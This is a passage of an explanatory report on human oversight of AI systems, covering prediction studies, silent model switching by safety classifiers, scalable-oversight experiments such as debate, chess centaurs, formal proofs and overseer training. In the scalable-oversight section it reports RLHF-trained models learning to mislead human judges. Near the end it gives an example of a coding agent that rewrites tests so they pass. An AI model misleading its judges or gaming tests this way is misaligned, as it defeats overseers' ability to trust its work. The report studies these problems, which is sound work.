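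Some of the failures show why experience with people is a poor guide to predicting AI systems. Llama-2-70B, an older model from Meta, correctly tracked which positions football players held after a series of swaps, but failed a nearly identical question in which the players started in different positions. A person who could answer the first question would almost certainly be able to answer the second.

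A model can also be better than another on every question and still serve its user worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user of the first soon learns to give it only arithmetic, while a user of the second may assume it can do all of mathematics and rely on it for problems it gets wrong.

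The survey measured first impressions, because participants saw only one answer from an unnamed model. The models are also several generations old. An overseer who works with the same agent every day has far more examples of its behavior to learn from.

People can also learn something about a model from the instructions they give it. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people each wrote standing instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their empathy predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.68, but they systematically overestimated some traits and underestimated others. So they had a fair idea of which instructions would make a chatbot more empathetic, but a worse idea of how empathetic it would be. The measured values came from activity inside the model rather than from its conversations, so the result is less direct evidence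 about behaviour.

### Asking the system to explain itself

Unlike an autopilot, a language model can explain its answers in plain English. The explanation could help a person predict the model's next answer, even though it may not describe how the model produced the first one. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a variation on the question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the variation. In a second phase, volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

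| How the second question differed | Correct predictions without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a word of quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Variation written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Variation written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
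| Variation written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour. But the volunteers gained only about fifteen correct predictions in 700, and an overseer who becomes much more confident but barely more accurate may be worse off. When the second question reversed an assumption, the volunteers did worse than chance, with or without the explanation.

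The explanations helped most when they stated a principle that also answered the second question. But a persuasive detail could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Hong and Roth give the example of an explanation that compared the work of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, which a volunteer wrongly took to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

AI systems that made the same kind of predictions gained much more from explanations, about 30 percentage points for a weaker one and 15 for a stronger one. An overseer might therefore do better to have another AI system read the explanations, but would then have a second system to understand.

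An overseer could also ask the system whether it is likely to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this by asking models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they could not. The estimates might therefore help an overseer decide which work to check first, but not which work needs no checking. The study tested the models without extended reasoning, which many of them can now do and which could make these estimates more or less accurate.

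### When the system changes by itself

What a person learns about a model can become outdated when the system changes. AI products now make something like uncommanded mode changes for safety reasons. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes one. Automatic classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If they flag a request to Opus 5 as potentially dangerous hacking, for example, the older, less capable Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

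The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, stored memories and web search results. So a user who has typed nothing suspicious may get a weaker model because of something on a web page. The user cannot know in advance what an agent will read, whereas a pilot can learn which speeds and heights trigger a mode change.

Anthropic shows the switch to a weaker model with a notice in the conversation and a label on the response naming the model that wrote it. The model menu then stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If the flagged request is still in the conversation, the switch may happen again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses until they decide what to do.

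This notice is clearer than the 737's mode display, but it helps only if somebody reads it. Claude Code switches models in the same way. Developers who leave the agent to work may return to find that a weaker model did the second half of the task, and what they know about the stronger model's mistakes may not apply to that half.

Businesses that build their own software on Claude have to set up the switching themselves. Without it, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a normal response rather than an error, with "refusal" given as the reason for stopping. A program that checks only for errors would miss the refusal.

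OpenAI's early version of this safeguard was harder to notice. Its *Cyber Safety* page explains that automatic monitors rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, to the less capable GPT-5.2. The request logs showed which model had answered, but when OpenAI published the page, only the latest test version of its command-line tool notified users. The company said it would add notices to its other products within days, and warned that the monitors might occasionally flag legitimate work.

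In the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user complained that the system had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found the name of the older model. This is a single unverified complaint, but airline crews often discover mode changes in the same way, by noticing that the system behaves differently. For some versions of the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows a message that a request needs extra safety checks and lets the user choose whether to switch to a faster, possibly less capable model.

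Anthropic briefly used a safeguard that limited Claude Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI, and deliberately did not tell the users affected (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It disclosed the policy in a 319-page technical document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the document as saying that Anthropic would modify the user's prompt or adjust the model itself, rather than switch to another model. A label naming the model would therefore have been correct even though the model was no longer behaving normally.

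A user who got one of these weakened answers could reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at that kind of work. The pilot who said "Oops, it didn't arm" drew a similar false conclusion after an automated system behaved unexpectedly. After researchers and developers protested, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Its newer model, Opus 5.5, visibly switches to Opus 5 for similar requests.

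Developers also change their products without announcing it. Goldman reports that users complained earlier in 2026 that such changes had made Claude Code worse.

An agent can change even when its developer does nothing. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software around it may drop or summarise earlier parts of the conversation, and an early instruction may be lost. Many agents also save notes that affect later sessions. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with this kind of memory is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. Lost instructions might explain why one developer in the Microsoft interviews saw an agent go off course during long stretches of work, but the developer could not have identified that cause from the agent's behaviour alone.

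### How a better AI can make a team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed that improving an AI system can harm a team if the change undermines what the person has learned. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI system called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. The correct answers were random, so players could not learn to do the task themselves and could improve only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

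For each of 150 objects, a player could accept Marvin's judgement or pay to have the correct answer worked out. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents. Paying for the answer earned nothing overall, because the cost cancelled the reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted would break even on average. But the mistakes followed a pattern. Marvin might be wrong about every blue square object, for instance, and a player who noticed this could accept everything else.

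After 75 objects, the researchers changed Marvin for some players so that it was right 85% of the time. One version made mistakes only on objects that were small as well as blue and square. This removed some old errors and added no new ones, and the teams did better. Another version was also right 85% of the time, but it made mistakes on objects Marvin had previously judged correctly. Those teams did worse than teams whose Marvin had not changed.

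The payments help to explain why. A player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would average 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the update was worth 15 cents to such a player, less than the penalty for accepting one new mistake. A smaller penalty would have made the update less harmful, and in a long enough game the players could have recovered their losses. Their performance stabilised again once they had learned the new pattern.

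Bansal and colleagues also measured how often updates introduce new mistakes in more realistic systems. They defined the compatibility of an update as

*C* = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

An update that adds no new mistakes has a compatibility of 1. The researchers compared models trained on 200 examples with versions trained on 5,000. In one pair, which predicted whether hospital patients would die, the second version was better overall, but its compatibility was 0.40, so it made mistakes on 60% of the cases the first had got right. The same type of model scored 0.66 for predicting whether borrowers would default and 0.72 for whether convicts would reoffend. Developers rarely begin with only 200 examples, so most real updates may cause less disruption.

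Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version with an extra penalty for mistakes the old one did not make. In these tests, a moderate penalty improved compatibility while reducing accuracy only a little, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably more. Developers would have to accept a slightly worse model to help people who had learned to supervise the old one, though those people might be better off with the more accurate model if they used it for long enough.

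### Can overseers keep up?

Bansal's players are the best evidence that people can learn how an AI system fails without understanding how it works. They learned which objects Marvin got wrong, and they learned the new pattern when its errors changed. Somebody overseeing an AI agent could likewise note which kinds of task it gets wrong and revise the notes after each update. Software developers already report doing this informally.

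But the game made learning much easier than most real work does. Players could see the features that predicted Marvin's mistakes, and they could tell at once from their score whether they had been right to accept. Marvin was also wrong often, about fifteen times before the update. If an agent fails at some kind of task one time in fifty, an overseer must check 114 results to have a 90% chance of seeing even one failure. Finding a pattern takes several failures, and a new version may arrive before the overseer has seen them. As systems improve, people therefore have fewer chances to learn where the systems still go wrong.

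Behaviour that varies between settings also makes prediction harder, because an overseer may learn a pattern that holds only for certain wording, files or tools. Richard and colleagues argue that testers face the same problem, and that nobody can judge how much operators should rely on an agent without a stable record of its performance for comparison. Mitchell and colleagues argue, in a position paper rather than an experiment, that an agent reasons, plans and uses tools so much and so quickly that a person may be unable to keep an accurate mental model of it even during a single task. People who cannot follow an agent's work will also find it hard to learn from it.

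Which side is right depends partly on what the overseer has to predict. Even approximate failure rates can help someone decide that an agent's database changes need more checking than its documentation, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to approve a particular command. In Rismani and colleagues' writing-assistant experiment, all the participants noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, yet they still accepted faulty ones.

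These experiments give no evidence that an overseer can predict a language model's next action as precisely as a pilot who knows an autopilot's rules can predict its next mode. There is better evidence that an overseer can gain rough, temporary knowledge of what a system tends to get wrong, although none of the experiments followed people overseeing a current agent through several updates.

Richard and colleagues suggest that test results for agents should expire under defined conditions. Overseers could treat their own knowledge of a system the same way, and check more work after a new model, a new tool or a change in the kind of task. But checking teaches overseers about the system only if they can recognise mistakes, and most tasks, unlike Bansal's game, don't produce a score afterwards that would reveal them. Overseers who cannot judge the work may therefore be unable to learn how the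 system fails.

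## What can an overseer judge who cannot do the AI's task?

A pilot who distrusts the autopilot can switch it off and land the aircraft, but a hospital manager who distrusts the software that reads brain scans can only switch it off, because she cannot read the scans herself. Overseers are more likely to be in the manager's position as AI systems take on work that few people can do. The contribution of an overseer who cannot do the task depends on which judgement the job requires.

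### Normal, right and acceptable

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hospital could divide oversight among several people, using the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. Clinical safety officers watch for drift, a change in the system's performance over time, and a senior radiologist audits individual diagnoses.

The safety officer has to judge whether the system is behaving normally. This takes understanding of that particular system, such as knowing how many scans in a hundred the software usually flags. If that number doubles in a week, the officer can raise the alarm without being able to recognise a haemorrhage. But the officer can't tell from the number alone whether the software has gone wrong or the hospital has admitted more accident victims. A mistake the software has always made will also look normal to the officer.

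The radiologist has to judge whether a particular output is right, which requires either domain competence or some independent way of checking.

Somebody must also judge whether the consequences are acceptable. A missed haemorrhage can kill, while a false alarm takes up some of a radiologist's time. How many false alarms a hospital should tolerate to avoid one missed haemorrhage depends on its staff, its patients and what people value. Judging this requires knowing the situation in which people will use the output. A patient who can't read a scan may still be the best person to decide whether to risk an operation, but needs somebody else to provide a reliable estimate of how likely the diagnosis is to be right.

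Gaube and colleagues propose separate layers of oversight for single outputs, for the system's behaviour over time, and for compliance with regulations and contracts. Their framework came out of a seminar, and they note that others have yet to test it. Mitchell and colleagues are less hopeful about overseers who lack domain competence. They argue that people need solid knowledge of the domain to intervene in a changing situation, and that those who start using AI agents while still learning a task may never acquire that knowledge.

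### The amateurs who beat the grandmasters

The best-known evidence that knowing the machine can matter more than knowing the task comes from chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, former world champion Garry Kasparov (2010) describes a "freestyle" tournament that the website Playchess held in 2005, in which players could use any computers and any human help they liked. Several groups of grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs with three computers won. Kasparov credits their skill at "coaching" the machines. He concludes that a weak player with a machine and a better process can beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

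Reports from the time confirm the outline. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had American ratings of 1685 and 1398, and some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. They used ordinary PCs and commercial chess programs, and had no help from titled players.

The details make the amateurs' win less surprising. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that six of the eight quarter-final teams consisted of titled players with computers, so chess skill hardly held teams back. The amateurs won the four-game final 2½ to 1½, with one win and three draws, and a draw in the game they won would have sent the match to a tie-break.

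The winners' own account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), also shows that they knew a lot about chess. They say their main strengths included opening preparation, the use of databases, and detailed knowledge of how each engine evaluated different kinds of position. They also thought they could see beyond an engine's horizon, the point at which it stops calculating ahead and estimates who is better. They usually picked up to three moves, divided the analysis between them, and compared the engines' evaluations.

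In the game that decided the final, they used an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of games on Playchess's server for engines. At move 23, almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. The two amateurs moved their queen instead. They thought their opponent's only sensible plan was to advance his central pawns, and after the queen move he would have to misplace his own queen to do so. They played the pawn move on the next turn. Knowing the engines' weaknesses may have encouraged them to look beyond the top recommendation, but they needed chess knowledge to find the alternative. Cramton, who had played for about nine years and coached a school team, was weak only by the standards of grandmasters.

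Later freestyle tournaments showed no consistent pattern. A team using Hydra, a chess supercomputer, won the second, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. The runner-up, Vasik Rajlich, was an expert on both chess and at least one machine, since he was an International Master, the title below grandmaster, and had written the chess engine Rybka. Nickel's *Xakru is the new Freestyle Champion* reports that two Czech players won the fourth tournament after coming tenth in the preliminaries. By 2007, a 32-processor machine playing without human help could finish first in the stage before the final, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

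### Does playing skill still count with an engine?

Testing whether better chess players get better results with engines takes more than one tournament. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) followed 112 players across three kinds of tournament. In conventional tournaments, people played without engines. In "centaur" tournaments, they could consult an engine at any time. In engine tournaments, people only selected, adjusted and managed the programs, which chose all the moves.

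| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main comparison | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, in moves by each side | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Effect of a higher personal rating | More wins, fewer losses | No more wins, very slightly fewer losses | No reliable effect |

In conventional games, an extra 183 rating points (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. With an engine available, the same advantage made almost no difference.

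The rating system helps to explain why. It predicts that a player whose rating exceeds the opponent's by *d* points will score on average

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The players had an average rating of just over 1800, and their engines averaged 3155. With *d* = −1355, a typical player would score about one point in 2,400 games against such an engine. Human and engine ratings are only roughly comparable, but the gap is so large that a player rated 2000 is barely better placed to correct the engine than one rated 1800.

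Kasparov had experienced a milder version of this in 1998. He beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 in rapid games. A month later, they played with a computer each, and the match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

Some people were consistently better than others at playing chess with engines. Krakowski and colleagues found that this ability was unrelated or even negatively related to ordinary chess skill. Riedl and Weidmann similarly found that solving problems with an AI is a separate ability from solving them alone. But Krakowski and colleagues inferred the ability from players' earlier results with engines and did not test what the players knew about engines. Some players might also have kept winning because they spent more time preparing or had faster computers.

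All 112 also played conventional tournament chess, with an average rating close to the worldwide average. So, like the cockpit studies, this study can't show how someone without basic skill at the task would have performed.

### What a human partner adds now

Engines have become much stronger since then. Correspondence chess, where games can last for years and the rules allow engines, shows most clearly what people can still add. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), written after he won the 32nd world championship, Edwards describes how he used to beat opponents who had the same software.

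In one game, a published analysis recommended castling. The engines of the time also recommended it, because it left White a pawn ahead. Edwards knew that the extra pawn was worthless, because Black could block its path and draw. He found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which White could win, although the win was too far ahead for the engines to calculate. He used both kinds of knowledge, since he knew that engines overvalued an extra pawn in such positions and knew enough about endgames to find a better move.

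Newer engines, which judge positions with neural networks trained on many examples, left him few such opportunities. In the world final, he planned to force an opponent's pawn forward by moving his pieces behind a fixed wall of pawns. He needed 37 moves to make the pawn advance one square. Finishing the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He had to try something else, and the game was drawn. One of his wins in that final resulted from a clerical error.

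In the next final, no game was won through play. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and 10 wins, and all 10 wins were due to the death of one of the players. Ten people shared the title. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reports that 54% of the games in the following final had finished by August 2026, all as draws.

The human partners may still contribute something despite these draws. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a partner who saved an engine from a rare mistake would get the same result as one who copied every move. The results therefore no longer show which partners have good judgement. A player can still judge whether the system is working normally, for example by noticing that the program has crashed or that he has typed in the wrong move. But judging whether a move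 is right has become almost impossible, even for the best players in the world.

### Non-experts judging expert answers

Most professional work doesn't end with a clear result, as a chess game does, so somebody has to judge the answer itself. Scalable oversight refers to ways of supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. Experiments on it usually give non-experts questions to which the researchers already know the answers.

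*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which non-experts answered exam questions on specialised subjects, and questions about a long text that they did not have time to read properly. Participants could discuss each question with a chatbot that was often wrong. With its help, they did substantially better than either they or the chatbot did alone. They must therefore have rejected some of its wrong answers, perhaps because its explanations contradicted one another or something they already knew. That chatbot was far weaker than current ones, and its mistakes were probably easier to notice.

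Other researchers have tested debate, in which two advisers argue for different answers and a non-expert judge chooses between them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), human advisers had read a story that the judges had not. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as the advisers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

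The judges in these debates knew very little about the two advisers, except that one of them had to be wrong. They lacked only the story, and could have answered the questions themselves if they had read it. Software showed them which quotations came from the text, so they had some solid evidence. An overseer who has never studied calculus is in a worse position when judging an answer to a calculus problem, because reading the full solution would not help.

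*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) examined the difference between lacking information and lacking ability, using weaker AI models as judges instead of people. Debate helped when the judge could not see a text that the debaters could. In mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge had the same information but less ability, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

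Many developers use human ratings to train models to give answers that people rate highly, which makes judging those answers even harder. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people who had only a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the model more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and by 18 for programming problems. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar evidence that people take fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer is correct.

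More recent results are also mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had members of the public judge factual claims about COVID-19, on which many already held firm opinions. Those who read a debate between two AI systems judged about 10% more accurately than those who heard from only one. People with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics did. In the 2026 coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the beginners had no second adviser to point out errors, and they missed most of the silent defects.

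Non-experts can therefore do better than guessing, especially when they can verify parts of the argument and someone has an incentive to point out flaws in the answer. In these experiments, they knew little about the AI beyond that it might be wrong. None of the experiments taught one group where that particular model tends to fail, so they don't show how much understanding the specific system would have helped.

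### Checks that replace judgement

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Few people could work out by hand which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. The person checking needs very little mathematics and no knowledge of the system that produced the answer.

For chess positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, players can look up the result of perfect play in a computer-generated database called a tablebase. For positions with more pieces, they can use a stronger engine to check moves. Krakowski and colleagues graded the moves in their study with Stockfish 10, an engine that had not been available to the players. Centaur games contained serious mistakes at 0.16 times the rate of conventional games. But an overseer of the most capable system in a field has no stronger one to consult,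 and a second system of similar strength may make the same mistakes.

Software tests are a weaker check because, as those silent defects showed, they cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

A machine-checked proof covers every case. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. A person can rely on the proof without following it or knowing which of them wrote it.

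That person does have to know what the proof is about. Suppose somebody asks an AI system to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians have not settled this question. A correct formal version would be:

*For every number N, there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime.*

Now suppose the formal version leaves out three words:

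*For every number N, there is a prime p such that p + 2 is also prime.*

The second statement is trivial, because *p* = 3 works for every *N*. The program would correctly accept a one-line proof, and a careless overseer might announce that the AI had solved a famous problem. Someone who understands the definition of twin primes can see that *N* no longer restricts *p*, even without knowing how to prove the real theorem. Checking the statement therefore takes some domain competence, but less than finding the proof.

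In October 2026, mathematicians faced this problem on a large scale when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Many included formal proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

Without a formal proof, a specialist has to read the manuscript's whole argument, which may take longer than the model took to write it. With one, the specialist can concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions express the theorem the manuscript claims, and whether the author has added any assumptions. This is harder than in the twin-prime example. In the release's result about the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, only people with advanced training could recognise a subtle mistake in a definition. The program also can't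 establish whether a theorem is new or worth knowing.

Most work that people want AI systems to do can't be formally proven correct. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a cover letter persuasive or a treatment right for a particular patient. Even for software, where formal proofs are possible, somebody must first state exactly what the program should do. If that person forgets about refunds, the proof won't cover them, just as the tests didn't.

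### Knowing when to distrust

An overseer who cannot do the task could still be useful by knowing where the system goes wrong. If an AI system produces 1,000 results a week, the overseer might know that it gets 40% wrong in one group of 100 similar cases and 1% wrong in the other 900, or about 49 errors in all. By sending those 100 cases to an expert, the overseer can get about 40 of the errors corrected in a tenth of the time the expert would need to check everything. An expert who did not know the system's weak point and checked 100 results at random would find about five errors.

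But this overseer needs an expert to send the cases to. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, knowing when Marvin was probably wrong would have been much less useful if players had been unable to pay for the correct answer.

If a system is right on only 30% of some recognisable group of yes-or-no questions, an overseer who cannot answer them can still reverse its answers and be right on 70%. But with four possible answers, rejecting a wrong one leaves three, and a guess among them will be right only a third of the time. A computer program or treatment plan may have countless alternatives, and knowing how the system tends to err will rarely show which is best. The overseer can also reject the output and do without it, which is safe if nothing urgent depends on it, but refusing to act on a brain scan could be as harmful as acting on a wrong diagnosis.

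An overseer who understands how a particular system behaves can therefore make some decisions about when to stop it or ask for help without being able to do the task, but can seldom work out what the answer should have been. That understanding usually depends on someone, not necessarily the overseer, having checked whether enough of the system's earlier work was correct. If an organisation has nobody who can do this, and no independent check to use instead, its overseers may be able to confirm that the system is behaving as it always has without knowing whether it was ever right.

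## What are supervisors taught, and what do the rules require them to know?

Training supervisors who don't understand their automation doesn't always improve their predictions of what it will do. In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998) gave a lesson to pilots who already flew the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner. Some of the pilots also got a new mode display.

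The lesson explained how the flight management system guides climbs and descents. Sherry and colleagues had counted 289 rules in this part of the software. The existing display showed only the outcome of these rules, as a pair of words. "PITCH" and "IDLE", for example, mean that the autopilot is controlling speed by raising or lowering the nose while the engines idle. More than three different behaviours produced that pair. The new display named what the aircraft was doing, for example "late descent".

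Feary and colleagues divided 27 pilots into three groups. The first used the existing display and had no extra training. The second used the same display after spending one and a half to two hours on a computer lesson the night before the flight. The third took the same lesson and used the new display. All the pilots made a simulated flight from Portland to Seattle, which the researchers stopped eight times to ask what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next. To predict the next mode display, pilots slid strips printed with speeds, altitudes and mode names until the ones they expected appeared in a row of windows.

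| Correct answers | No training | Training | Training and new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next mode display | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Describing the current situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Describing the next situation | 79% | 77% | 83% |

Pilots with both the lesson and the new display did significantly better than untrained pilots. Pilots with only the lesson did not do significantly better, although the report's summary says training improved performance. The report also says the lesson-only group averaged higher than the untrained group on every measure, but the lesson-only group scored slightly lower overall when describing the next situation. Most pilots who took the lesson liked it, and twelve rated it good or excellent, so their approval was a poor guide to what they had learned.

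With so few pilots, the experiment could have missed a real benefit of seven percentage points. The prediction task was also easier for the group with the new display, who had to choose one descriptive name while the others had to choose two technical ones. Nobody used the new display without the lesson, so the experiment cannot show how much the lesson contributed to that group's success. Because the pilots flew the next day, the experiment also didn't measure what they would remember a year later.

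### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Trainers can also let people experience the automation's failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with the help of a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the system missed, while the others only heard that it might fail.

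Those who had experienced the misses relied less on the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors (overlooking a problem because the machine has not reported it). But they were just as likely as the others to make commission errors (following a wrong recommendation). Their distrust of the alarms did not extend to the system's diagnoses. In a similar experiment, trainees who had seen the system give wrong diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

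This suggests that training for AI overseers should include the failures that matter in the job. A programmer who has seen an agent's code crash may learn to look for crashes but still accept code that runs and gives the wrong answer. The comparison group's training, which resembled a general warning that AI makes mistakes, was less effective than experience even against the one type of error that experience reduced.

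It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures of an automated aid influenced people more strongly than good experiences with it, but a reliable system provides many good experiences. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants seemed to become less suspicious after a single correct task. Trainers would probably have to repeat the exercise, or slip known errors into ordinary work.

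The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects novices and experts, individuals and teams. Bahner and colleagues' trainees made fewer errors of one type but still made others, so their results are compatible with the review's conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate. An organisation can therefore expect failure training to reduce the number of errors its overseers miss, but should not rely on it alone to protect against dangerous ones.

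### From a small aeroplane to a jet

Training would be very expensive if supervisors had to learn every system from scratch. In *Learning about Cockpit Automation* (2003), Stephen Casner tested whether some of the learning carries over from one system to another. He taught pilots to use the navigation computer, autopilot and steering guidance of a small training aeroplane, then gave them similar tasks with an airliner's automation. They completed about three-quarters of the tasks at the first attempt. Comparison with a control group suggested that they had succeeded by applying principles learned in the small aeroplane.

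Someone who has used one autopilot knows that a pilot must set a target and then select a mode to achieve it. This knowledge is more specific than knowing how to fly and more general than knowing one aircraft's modes. But most of Casner's tasks involved operating the automation, which the pilots in the 737-300 study could also do well. They had trouble predicting what it would do in unusual situations, and those predictions depend on details that differ between systems.

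The same distinction may hold for AI agents. Someone who has worked with one coding agent can probably bring useful habits to the next, such as dividing the work into pieces small enough to test. Knowledge of the first agent's particular mistakes is less likely to transfer. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who had used agents more did not fix more hidden defects.

### Procedures or a working model?

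Teaching pilots only a limited set of procedures makes complicated automation seem simpler, but Mauro and colleagues argue that it leaves pilots with nothing to reason from when no procedure fits the situation.

The argument for teaching procedures is that theory takes time to teach and may not change what people do. Two experiments from the 1980s give apparently conflicting evidence. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1984), Kieras and Bovair taught people to operate a simple control panel with switches and indicator lights. One group learned only the steps, while the other first learned that the panel controlled a weapon on a fictional spaceship and how energy flowed from one component to the next. The second group learned the procedures faster, remembered them better and found more shortcuts.

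Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The Effects of Type of Knowledge upon Human Problem Solving in a Process Control Task*, had people run a simulated plant and diagnose its failures. Some learned procedures, some the principles by which the plant worked, some both and some neither. A written test confirmed that the groups knew different things. Those with procedures kept the plant steadier, but knowing the principles had no apparent effect on performance, even in unfamiliar failures, where theory is supposed to help.

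The results may differ because Kieras and Bovair's theory was easier to use in choosing an action. In a further experiment, they found that it helped to know which control affected which component, while the story about the spaceship and the general principles behind the device added little. Somebody who knows that power reaches a component only through a certain switch can work out that the switch must be on. Morris and Rouse's principles described how the plant's variables affected one another, but operators still had to work out which action would help while the plant kept running. The difference could instead be due to the plant being much more complicated than the panel.

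Mauro and colleagues propose a middle course. Pilots need not know how engineers built the automation, but for each mode they should be able to answer four questions:

- What is the automation controlling?
- What data is it using?
- What target is it pursuing?
- What will it do when it reaches the target, or fails to?

The MD-11 shows why these questions are useful. Its flight management system calculates the most efficient descent path, and two of its behaviours deal with an aircraft that is not following that path as planned. The existing display shows "PITCH" and "IDLE" for both, and only the target speed differs.

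| Question | Late descent | Descent overspeed |
|---|---|---|
| What is it controlling? | Speed, by moving the nose, with the engines at idle | The same |
| What data is it using? | The aircraft has flown past the point where it should have started down | The calculated path is too steep to follow without gaining too much speed |
| What target is it pursuing? | A speed about 10 knots below the limit, to get back to the path quickly | The slower speed planned for the descent |
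| What happens next? | The aircraft descends until it rejoins the path | The aircraft holds its speed until the path becomes shallower and meets it |

A pilot who knew only the answer to the first question could not tell the two apart. A pilot who also knew the other answers would know, in a late descent, to expect the aircraft to speed up and to check whether it can still get low enough before the next altitude limit.

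Mauro and colleagues based their four questions on a survey and did not test a course that used them. Pilots who could answer all four might still be surprised by the automation. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro calls such knowledge only a framework, which pilots have to keep filling with current information. They have to know where to find that information, look at it, interpret it correctly and relate it to what they want the aircraft to do. A pilot who has learned the framework in a course may still not look at the information during a busy approach.

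An organisation could ask similar questions about an AI agent. For a coding agent, the answers might be that it can change files in one project but not the live database, reads the user's instructions and whatever it finds on the web, tries to make the tests pass, and rewrites the code if they fail. An overseer who knew this would have good reason to check whether the agent had rewritten the tests instead. But only some of these answers are fixed. The software around the agent can strictly limit which files it changes, while what it does after a failed test may vary between attempts.

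### Should the machine change instead?

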